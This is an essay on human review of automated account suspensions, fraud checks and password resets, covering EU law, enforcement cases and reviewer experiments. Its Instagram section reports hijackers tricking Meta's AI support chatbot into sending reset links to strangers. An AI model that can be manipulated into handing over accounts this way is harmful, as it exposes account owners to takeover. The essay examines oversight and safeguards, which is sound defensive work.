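The EU's Digital Services Act gives suspended users rights whatever a company promises. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and to reverse a decision when the complaint shows that neither the law nor the platform's own rules justified it. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

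Griffin and Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog that this does not require a person to read every complaint. On their reading, a platform could let software decide the phone seller's appeal while qualified staff monitored the software and checked samples of its decisions. But the same sentence of Article 20(6) gives some support to the opposite view, because it bars *decisions* that rest solely on automated means. If software alone rejects the seller's appeal, it is hard to see what else that decision rests on.

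So far, the European Commission's action against Meta has dealt with more basic problems. The Commission opened formal proceedings in April 2024 and in 2025 announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Commission found that the platforms' appeals did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence.

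Not letting users add evidence to an appeal is a serious defect, even if a person decides every appeal. The phone seller's delivery receipts would clear her, but a reviewer who cannot receive them has the same case file as the first reviewer. Requiring a human decision would then mostly correct errors of judgement and leave errors caused by missing information in place.

In November 2026, the European Commission accepted Meta's commitments to change how users report illegal content and complain about Meta's decisions, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the commitments became legally binding on 30 November and that Meta has four months to carry them out. For example, users must be able to reach the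 reporting tool within two clicks, when they previously needed between 11 and 20.

Meta averted a possible fine by agreeing. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and lists wrongful account bans among the unsolved problems. Making complaints easier should still help some banned users, because more of them will appeal. In the opening example, raising the share of honest users who appeal from 20% to 60% triples the number who get their accounts back, even if the reviewers are no more accurate. But the proceedings took 31 months to produce binding commitments, and Meta gives suspended users 180 days to appeal, so people who lost their accounts when the case began ran out of time long before it ended.

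### When does a human decision count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions when a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

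Losing an account that provides someone's income probably affects them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. It is less clear that losing a rarely used hobby account does. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies have a reason to add a person who approves everything. If that were enough to avoid Article 22, users would lose its protections even if the reviewer caught no errors.

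European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines under which human involvement must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same logic, the phone seller could argue that the model's score of 0.91 was itself an automated decision if reviewers almost always suspend accounts with such scores. However, SCHUFA was separate from the lenders, and the court did not consider scores that a platform passes to its own reviewers.

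The closest ruling on account changes came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. The company argued that Article 22 did not apply because employees in a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it for deactivations that had ended drivers' access to their work. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person before deciding.

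Under the ruling, a company has to show that a reviewer really assessed the case, not just that one was involved. The court judged the evidence that Uber had produced about a few decisions. It did not measure how many errors Uber's employees caught, and its finding does not establish that the drivers were innocent. Reviewers can reach the right decision despite an inadequate procedure, or make a mistake even if they are well qualified and interview the driver.

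The features the court looked for are also indirect evidence of accuracy. Qualifications should help reviewers recognise mistakes, and a conversation may bring out facts the software did not have. A company that wanted stronger evidence could plant false fraud allegations among its reviewers' cases and measure how many they reject. If they rejected most of them, it would be difficult to call their role symbolic.

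### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, avoids the argument about "solely" by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a driver or courier. The worker is entitled to written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review should get an answer within two weeks.

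The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and to give them the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It protects these employees from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection matters because a reviewer who expects trouble for rejecting a recommendation has a reason to approve it even after noticing a mistake.

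Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Workers in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and must rely on the GDPR and existing national law. It is too early to know whether requiring a human decision reduces wrongful deactivations.

The directive does not cover many account holders. The phone seller earns money through her account, but she is not covered because she sells goods rather than doing work that the platform organises. She would have to rely on the Digital Services Act and perhaps Article 22. A courier on a delivery app would have the right to a human decision, even if the courier used the app once a month and the seller supported a family with her account.

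These laws regulate who decides, what that person must be able to do, and how the user can respond, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could comply with all of them and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

### Should a person read every appeal?

Griffin and Stallman argue that reading every complaint would be impractical and could make moderation worse. They cite a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Facebook already had 15,000 moderators, whose quotas left them no time to consider individual decisions carefully. If the law gives moderators more complaints to read, Griffin and Stallman expect them to approve more automated decisions without proper scrutiny. The Digital Services Act does little to prevent this because it hardly regulates reviewers' pay, training or working conditions.

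A rough calculation supports part of their argument. If a person spent one minute on each of the 165 million appealed decisions in the EU, the reviews would take 2.75 million hours, or about 1,700 years of full-time work at 1,600 hours a year. Large platforms could staff that between them. But one minute is not enough to study an account's history, and ten minutes per appeal would take about 17,000 years. A duty to review every appeal therefore gives platforms a strong incentive to review each one quickly.

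The main argument for appeals, at least where someone has lost an account, is that reviewing them should catch more errors for the same effort than reviewing the original recommendations, because a larger share of the appealed decisions are wrong. In the example from the section on measurement, 5% of the original recommendations were wrong, compared with 16% of the appealed suspensions. To reduce the number of errors, reviewers of the original recommendations needed a catch rate more than 19 times their false override rate, while reviewers of the appeals need one only about five times as high.

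Suppose a reviewer spots 70% of wrongful suspensions but also clears 10% of scammers. In the original queue of 10,000 recommendations, the reviewer would catch 350 wrongful suspensions but wrongly clear 950 scammers.

If 180 of the 300 honest users appealed and the same reviewer granted 70% of their appeals, 126 would be restored. The reviewer would also restore 93 of the 931 scammers who appeal, so total errors would fall by 33.

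Reviewers may do worse on appeals than in the original queue. An earlier reviewer has already missed the errors in appealed cases, so they are probably harder to spot than average. New evidence from the user can make up for this, which is another reason to let people submit it.

Suspensions are also a small and unusually harmful part of the total. A company can give a banned user ten minutes of a reviewer's time without doing the same for everyone whose comment was removed. Griffin and Stallman agree that the loss of an account deserves a more thorough review. They also want the human supervisor to correct the model's training examples when its mistake led to a wrongful ban, so that one successful appeal can protect other users. But if the supervisor reverses a ban by mistake, the model would learn to overlook real violations.

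Griffin and Stallman suggest an exception to human review for cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. This is understandable, because spammers could file endless appeals and use up the reviewers' time, but it could also block appeals from users wrongly classified as spammers. The platform suspended the phone seller because her repetitive listings looked like a scammer's. If it applied the exception to her, the classification she disputed would prevent a person from hearing her appeal. A company that excludes such appeals from human review could at least have reviewers decide a random sample of them, and end the exclusion if many of those users turn out to be honest.

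## What happens in customer service, fraud checks and account recovery?

An appeal helps an owner less when the account has been given to a stranger than when it has been suspended, so in account recovery it is especially important to stop a wrongful change before it takes effect. Fraud checks are more like suspensions, because the usual mistake is to freeze an honest person's money.

As with appeals, the public evidence consists mostly of individual failures, here ones big enough to attract regulators, lawyers or journalists.

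### Password resets sent to strangers

From 17 April to 31 May 2026, strangers could use Meta's support system to take over Instagram accounts. Meta gave these dates in the *Notice of security incident* (2026) it sent to affected users. An AI-assisted tool in this system helps people who cannot log in, partly by emailing them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check properly whether the person asking had supplied the email address on the account, so it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the owner. Strangers could then log in unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

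The hijackers used some of the accounts for political messages. Isaac and Tan (2026) report in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that posts deriding Donald Trump appeared on Barack Obama's former White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. Hijackers also took over the accounts of a Space Force official and a home security company.

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the attack had affected 20,225 users, according to *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026). A later figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, from internal Meta documents that the *New York Times* saw, is not a correction of the first. According to the documents, hackers got into about 20,000 of those accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may have protected many of the roughly 14,000 accounts they did not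 get into.

Even the lower figure may include people who were not victims. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users in the state was an upper bound, because some of the real owners may have logged in themselves.

Meta denies that the AI was at fault. It told regulators that the support tool had worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate code path. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) instead describes hackers tricking the chatbot. Both descriptions may be fair. The chatbot went along with requests it should have refused, and the software behind it should have blocked those requests whatever the chatbot did. The distinction affects the remedy. A more capable chatbot might have refused more of the requests, but without the software check, every account would still have depended on the chatbot's judgement.

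In March 2026, Meta promised to keep people involved in its most critical decisions. It gave appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police as examples. The examples did not include password resets, although a wrongful reset can do as much damage as a wrongful ban.

Automation also helps real owners. Meta told the *Times* that its automated support agents had increased the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% the previous year. Making everyone wait for a reviewer might lose some of this benefit, and would give hijackers more time in accounts they had already stolen.

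### Would a reviewer have noticed the wrong address?

Suppose Meta had required a reviewer to approve every reset. The reviewer would see a case file in which someone says they cannot log in and the AI system recommends sending a link to the address they supplied. If the file showed only that address, nothing would look wrong. The file would be even more misleading if the software marked the address as verified without confirming that the check took place.

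A reviewer who saw the old and new addresses side by side could notice the mismatch, but for this particular error, a simple software rule could make the same comparison at far lower cost and without fatigue. Meta's remedy was to check the address automatically before any reset.

The rule also blocks some owners who really have lost access to their old email address. A person can help them by asking for other evidence. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask for a reset and 1,000 of them give an address that is not on the account. Of these, 300 are thieves and 700 are owners. The company could refuse all 1,000 or send them to reviewers with a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 20%.

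| Policy | Accounts given to thieves | Owners turned away | Cases for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse every mismatch | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Review every mismatch | 60 | 140 | 1,000 |

Compared with refusing everyone, review helps 560 more owners but gives 60 accounts to thieves. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, this is worthwhile only if giving an account to a thief does less than about nine times as much harm as turning away its owner. That might be true of a dormant hobby account. If a business depends on the account, the company may do better to refuse the change and offer a slower way to prove ownership. In either case, reviewers do not need to look for this error in the 9,000 requests with a matching address.

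Reviewers could also have shortened the attack by checking resets afterward. The share of the tool's resets that went to strangers is not public, but suppose it was 1%. If someone had taken 100 random resets a day and compared the address each one went to with the address previously on the account, the chance of finding at least one wrongful reset would have been 63% on the first day (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% within three days. Meta discovered the problem after more than six weeks. These checks would have helped only if the reviewer could see the previous address.

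### Help-desk staff who allegedly skipped the check

People also give strangers access to accounts. In July 2025, Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the IT company that staffed its help desk. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a hacker phoned the desk, asked for new passwords and got them. The case suggests that having a person approve account changes is not enough to stop a wrongful one. It involved employees' accounts rather than customers', and it is not evidence of over-reliance on AI, because no AI system had recommended the resets.

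Clorox says it had given the staff a clear procedure, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). They were supposed to send callers to a tool that verified their identity and let them reset their own password. If the tool was unavailable, they had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After a reset, they had to email the employee and the manager.

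In one alleged call reported by The Record, the help-desk worker asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network, and the caller replied that they did not have a password for that either. The worker then agreed to reset both passwords "without any further questioning or identity verification", according to the lawsuit.

Cognizant denies responsibility. It told Carrier Management (2025) that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three conversations, but Clorox chose them, and they cannot show how often the same staff turned impostors away.

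If the allegations are true, the help desk workers knew about the check and did not do it, whereas in the Instagram case Meta's software omitted a check, apparently without anyone noticing. More instructions might not have helped, since Clorox says its service desk manager already held weekly meetings with Cognizant's managers about the rules. It could have been more effective to lock the reset function until the worker entered a manager's name and username that matched the company's records. This still would not have stopped callers who knew those details, and an outsider can often find out who someone's manager is.

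Clorox also says that Cognizant repeatedly assured it that staff were following the procedure. Such assurances don't show how often staff catch impostors. Clorox could have measured this by having testers phone the desk and pretend to be locked-out employees, much like the mystery shopping that Britain's data protection regulator suggests. If the desk had given most of them new passwords, Clorox would have learned about the problem before a real attack.

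### Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

Companies trying to stop thieves can also lock out the customers they want to protect. During the pandemic, 12 American states paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards from Bank of America. When cardholders reported a payment they had not made, the law required the bank to investigate. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank's investigations could at first include comparing where the payment was made with where the customer lived, watching footage from cash machines and contacting the customer.

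After a surge of claims in the summer of 2020, the bank replaced these steps with an automated fraud filter. From 28 September, the bank rejected any claim that met at least one of the filter's three indicators. It also froze the account, except during a period when the freezes failed to take effect. A customer with a frozen account could not use the benefits already on the card or receive new ones. The filter may have been much simpler than the AI systems that companies use now, but the bank acted on its results without further investigation.

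The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that the bank rejected in this way by June 2021, and it defines the people who made them as cardholders wrongly refused by the bank. The CFPB's order does not give the number of claims that the filter rejected correctly, so the filter's error rate is unknown.

In an internal presentation from September 2020, Bank of America acknowledged that deciding whether claims were fraudulent would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The volume led the bank to drop individual review altogether. Griffin and Stallman worry that a high volume of cases will instead lead reviewers to approve everything.

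The bank even applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, then took the money back. Because the filter and the investigations had reached opposite conclusions, the bank had good reason to review these claims again, and checking a random sample would have shown which method was more reliable. Instead, until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the customer asked.

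Until March 2021, the bank generally required Californians to prove their identity to the state's employment department, rather than to the bank, to get an account unfrozen. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week. The following month it was resolving 1% of calls. The bank made an exception only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Some customers went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

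In March 2021, the bank began letting cardholders verify their identity directly with the bank. That would help honest people recover their accounts faster, but the bank kept using the filter alone to reject claims until June. An owner could therefore regain the card and still not get the stolen money back.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. Both regulators ordered it to compensate customers. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. The OCC terminated its order in June 2026, according to *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026).

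The CFPB's order forbids the bank from freezing these accounts "solely" because of an automated filter. As with the European rule on automated decisions, a company might try to satisfy this by having a person approve every freeze. But the order also requires the bank to consider all relevant information, including its own records, when it investigates a claim, so a reviewer who looked only at the filter's result would not comply.

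This is strong evidence that removing investigation can harm many honest people, but weaker evidence about how accurate the investigations were, because the regulators did not publish an error rate for the months before the filter.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

A case from Michigan comes closer to comparing decisions made with and without human review. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system to identify people who had supposedly obtained benefits by fraud. The system decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. An investigator who received a computer-generated accusation had a job similar to that of a reviewer deciding whether to suspend a customer's account, although these cases involved public benefits.

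The agency later re-examined the findings. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency first decided | Fraud findings | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

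Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a better-known figure, that 93% of the findings were wrong, after the agency had checked only some of the cases. At that stage, the agency had reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). If all 22,427 were among the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. Either the later cases were stronger or the agency had begun to judge them differently.

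The final figures cover only cases that ended in a fraud finding. The table omits cases in which an investigator rejected the accusation, so it doesn't give the catch rate. The figures therefore don't establish that investigators roughly halved the error rate, although they seem to at first.

To estimate how many errors the investigators caught, we need to know how many of the accusations they received were wrong. Suppose it was 85%, the same as in the other group. Of every 1,000 accusations, 850 would be wrong and 150 right. If the investigators accepted all 150 correct ones, they would have accepted about 118 wrong ones, since 118 out of 268 is 44%. They would then have caught the other 732 errors, or 86%, compared with the 82% that Beck and colleagues found for the most obvious mistakes in their experiment.

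But the investigators may have received better cases to begin with. If only 44% of the accusations they received were wrong, they could have reached the same result by rejecting cases at random. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups randomly, and it does not explain in its summary how the system chose which ones to refer. The system may have sent investigators the cases with more evidence, or those in which the claimant had replied to questions. The true catch rate could therefore be anywhere from very good to no better than chance.

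The figures also leave out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed. This would distort the comparison if wrongly accused people were more likely to appeal in one group than in the other.

### Why investigators did not stop more of the false accusations

Even if the investigators helped, almost half of the fraud findings in their cases were reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement, and few of them look like simple carelessness.

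In 72% of these reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to about $460 a week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. Investigators used the same faulty rule as the computer, so one who followed it correctly would have confirmed the false accusation. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

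Missing information accounted for much of the rest. In 15% of the reversals, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it received the relevant information only after making its decision. An investigator could have caught some of these errors by contacting the claimant or waiting longer, but not by studying the case file more carefully.

Another 5% involved people who had not been overpaid, which rules out fraud. A careful reviewer should have had the best chance of noticing a mistake in these cases.

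A reversal also did not always mean that the person was entitled to the money. In its final results, the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not due, but had not intended to commit fraud. In the cases with averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so some of these people may have been guilty. The 44% is therefore the share of findings the agency could no longer support, which is probably higher than the share of people who were innocent.

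Michigan has allowed only trained staff to make fraud findings since August 2015. This is not a test of human review either, because the agency also changed its rules, leadership and training in the following years.

A platform could repeat Michigan's mistake if it told both its model and its reviewers to treat dozens of near-identical listings as proof of a scam. The phone seller in the earlier example would lose her account even if the reviewer read every listing. The company would have to question the rule to find the error, perhaps after noticing that many suspended sellers could produce delivery receipts.

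### Support agents and suggested replies

Customer service provides better data on everyday work with AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during customer text chats, and agents could use, change or ignore them. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

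The agents followed about 38% of the suggestions. Those who followed them more closely at the start gained more, which suggests that the suggestions were useful on average. But the agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them more closely may have differed in other ways, such as being more willing to learn.

The study measured productivity, and the researchers did not count how many suggestions were wrong or how many of those the agents rejected. Like an approval rate, the 38% does not show how well agents catch errors, because an agent may ignore a suggestion because it is wrong, because it is irrelevant or because they have already started typing something better. The small fall in quality among the best agents is consistent with over-reliance, since they may have replaced good answers of their own with weaker suggestions, but it could have other causes.

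Problems resolved per hour could be a misleading measure for account changes. If an impostor asks for a new email address and the agent grants it, the conversation ends quickly and the customer seems satisfied. A careful agent who asks for more proof of identity takes longer and may leave the request unresolved. A company that judged its review step by this measure might conclude that the reviewers who approved the most requests did the best work.

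No company or researcher appears to have published a controlled trial of an approval queue for refunds, password resets or other account changes. Experiments have tested whether explanations help fraud analysts, but not whether a company should have a reviewer at all. The companies in these cases haven't published a catch rate either. Refunds would be the easiest account change to test, because a wrong approval costs the company a known amount and it can pay a wrongly refused customer later.

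## What do reviewers need to see?

The information a company shows its reviewers limits which errors they can catch, however careful they are. For example, a reviewer of Instagram password resets could have caught the wrong email address only if the case file also showed the right one.

A case file can contain the AI's verdict, its argument for that verdict, and evidence the reviewer can check independently. For the phone seller, the verdict is the recommendation to suspend her, along with the score of 0.91. The argument might be that her repetitive listings resemble a scammer's. The evidence would include the listings, her buyers' messages and her delivery receipts. The argument is accurate but supports the wrong verdict. The reviewer can find the error by checking the receipts, which show that the phones arrived.

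Researchers have tested several of these displays, but not on account changes. A few experiments used professional moderators or fraud analysts, while the others had members of the public do tasks such as puzzles, fact-checking and legal classification.

### Marking the relevant words

Software can mark the words in a post that seem to break a rule. The mark is the AI's opinion, but a reviewer can check it immediately by reading the surrounding sentence. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 short English posts, 800 in each of three displays. One display showed only the post, another added the general rule the post had supposedly broken, and the third marked the words that named the target and those that contained the abuse.

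The posts came from a public research collection. People made the correct explanations because the best available model was too inaccurate. The researchers then added errors to imitate a fallible AI system. In each display, 80% of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation, 10% were hateful but had a wrong one, and 10% broke no rule. In one harmless post that repeated an insult about women to reject it, the faulty explanation marked the insult but not the rejection.

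| Added to the post | Change in average time | Moderators who became faster | Moderators who became slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | +0.02 seconds | 20% | 28% |
| Marked words | −1.34 seconds | 36% | 12% |

Moderators took about 18 seconds per post, and the marked words cut that time by 7.4%. In eight hours of uninterrupted work, that would let a moderator judge about 127 more posts. The general rule made no significant difference, and only 8% of the moderators said they had used it consistently, compared with 60% for the marked words. Experienced moderators presumably know the rules already. Novices may need more than a written rule, since participants in the emissions experiment missed most rule-based errors even with the rules on the screen.

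Accuracy did not change significantly with either display, even on harmless posts and posts with wrong explanations. This is encouraging, but only the harmless posts could reveal over-reliance on a wrong verdict. Hateful posts with wrong explanations still had the right verdict, so a moderator who followed it blindly would have answered correctly. The 25 moderators made 2,000 judgements of harmless posts with each display, which was probably enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but might have missed a drop of a point or two.

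The moderators could also read each post in full within seconds, and they stressed that they still needed to do so for context. They might be more likely to accept a wrong verdict when the evidence against it is outside the post, such as in an account's message history. They said their ordinary cases are difficult because of slang, unfamiliar symbols and missing cultural context. Marking words in a post does not explain the slang or symbols, or supply the missing context.

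Marks that show reviewers where to look may improve accuracy more when the material is too long to examine in full. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested hints on people who regularly review videos for Google. These reviewers have limited time for each video and hundreds of detailed policies to apply. One version of the hints was a graph along the video's timeline that peaked where a model suspected a violation. A later version proposed specific segments, which reviewers could accept or reject.

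The researchers treated the decisions of more experienced reviewers as correct. On videos with hints, the graph raised both precision and recall by about 4% in relative terms. Adding the proposed segments raised precision by another 7% and recall by another 14%. The graph also cut reviewing time by 20% on videos longer than half an hour.

Reviewers accepted 35% of the segments the software proposed, though the researchers had set it so that at least 40% should be right. Reviewers also found many violations themselves, as 56% of the segments they marked did not overlap with any proposed segment. Together with the gains in precision and recall, this suggests that they checked the software's proposals and kept looking elsewhere. But the experienced reviewers may have seen the proposals too, in which case a wrong proposal could have misled both groups without lowering the measured accuracy.

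A hint that is wrong more than half the time can still help, because it only directs the reviewer to a few seconds of video, but a recommendation to suspend an account would be useless at that error rate.

### Reasons for the verdict

The closest evidence on account suspensions comes from *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), in which fraud analysts judged real online transactions with increasing amounts of information. The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the transaction data, and less accurate when they also saw the model's score. Adding explanations of which features had influenced the score recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

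In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) changed an earlier experiment to resemble the analysts' real work more closely and found no evidence that the same kinds of explanation helped. The apparent benefit in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from its design.

These explanations listed influential features, such as the amount of a payment. Language models can instead write fluent explanations, which are easier to read but may convince people too easily. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 320 people AI predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive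 or extremely persuasive explanation from a language model.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw explanations tended to follow the AI more often, but only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase over the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive ones may have put people off. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, much of the additional reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, so that result needs confirmation.

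Overall accuracy can hide a fall in the catch rate, as it may have in the used-car experiment. If an AI system is wrong in 30% of cases, people who accept 10 percentage points more of its wrong predictions and about 4.3 points more of its correct ones are as accurate as before.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Participants got 37% right on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation.

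Explanations worked much better for questions of verbal logic. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave people questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI system that was wrong on four out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only its answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they also accepted more of its correct answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5% without) and were more accurate overall than the AI alone.

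One likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument against the question sentence by sentence, while a description of a pattern of shapes is harder to verify. But the experiments used different AI models, and each group in the logic experiment had only 20 people, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference. Even with the best display, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

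Splitting the AI's assessment by source may not help reviewers catch more errors. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, while others saw only the overall verdict. When the two assessments agreed, participants who saw them accepted more of the correct advice (80.0%, compared with 70.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the two disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

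The participants had no good reason to be reassured when the AI's two assessments agreed. Both came from the same model, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right just as often when the assessments disagreed. A case file could give reviewers the same false reassurance by showing separate scores for a seller's posts, payment links and selling pattern, since all three might be high because of the same repetitive listings.

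### Arguments for and against

If a case file gives reasons only for the recommended verdict, reviewers have to think of the objections themselves. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative on 450 people in Germany. Participants looked for illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and chose the law each one broke. They were users reporting content, not reviewers deciding what to do about it.

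A third of the participants had no AI help, and another third saw one suggested law with a reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Each person with AI help handled one illegal post for which the AI's advice was correct and one for which it was wrong. The AI's wrong choice was a closely related law, one that was too broad, or one unrelated to the post.

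| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was correct | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the wrong law was closely related to the right one, which was also the error that misled people most. An irrelevant law was easier to reject with either display. Even with arguments on both sides, the AI's wrong law had stronger support than the alternatives, so participants could not find the right law by choosing the best-supported option. But the two displays also differed in whether the software selected an option in advance, which may explain part of the improvement.

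This display's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. The difference between 86.7% and 82.0% may be due to chance. If it is real, showing arguments on both sides raises overall accuracy only when more than about 14% of recommendations are wrong. If 5% were wrong, people would choose correctly 81.6% of the time with arguments on both sides, compared with 84.7% with a single suggestion. A company could still prefer the slower display if it considered wrongful suspensions much worse than missed scammers.

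Recognising the right rule does not necessarily lead to a proportionate penalty. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe action, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. The difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that seeing both sides made people more restrained. A reviewer could likewise identify the right rule and still suspend someone who deserved a warning.

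Showing several options can also reduce the number of errors people catch. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. One form of help showed people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions the model got wrong, the most common answer among three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%.

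People often failed to recognise the right answer even when it was listed. On the lie-detection questions, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one. The display did not show which answer the AI preferred, so the reasons alone may have misled them. On detailed unsafe plans, the share of correct judgements fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

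A checklist may have the same effect on reviewers if software fills it in, as when a case file arrives with "identity confirmed" already ticked. In another form of help, the AI divided each question into parts and answered those it was confident about. When the model's answer was wrong, people with this help answered correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% without help. On questions about different cultures, the AI had filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

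Shi and colleagues treat their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may have contributed to these results. Their findings are also compatible with those of Sekwenz and colleagues, who compared arguments about several options with a single recommendation rather than with unaided work. Seeing several options may mislead people less than seeing one recommendation but more than working unaided. Also, only the display in the German experiment included arguments against each option.

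### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to display an AI fact-checker's work that helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences from AI-generated answers. They concentrated on 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about, much as a platform sends doubtful accounts to its review queue. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, including its search results, the quotations it selected from websites, its reasoning and its verdict.

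| Display | Correct decisions when the AI was right | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
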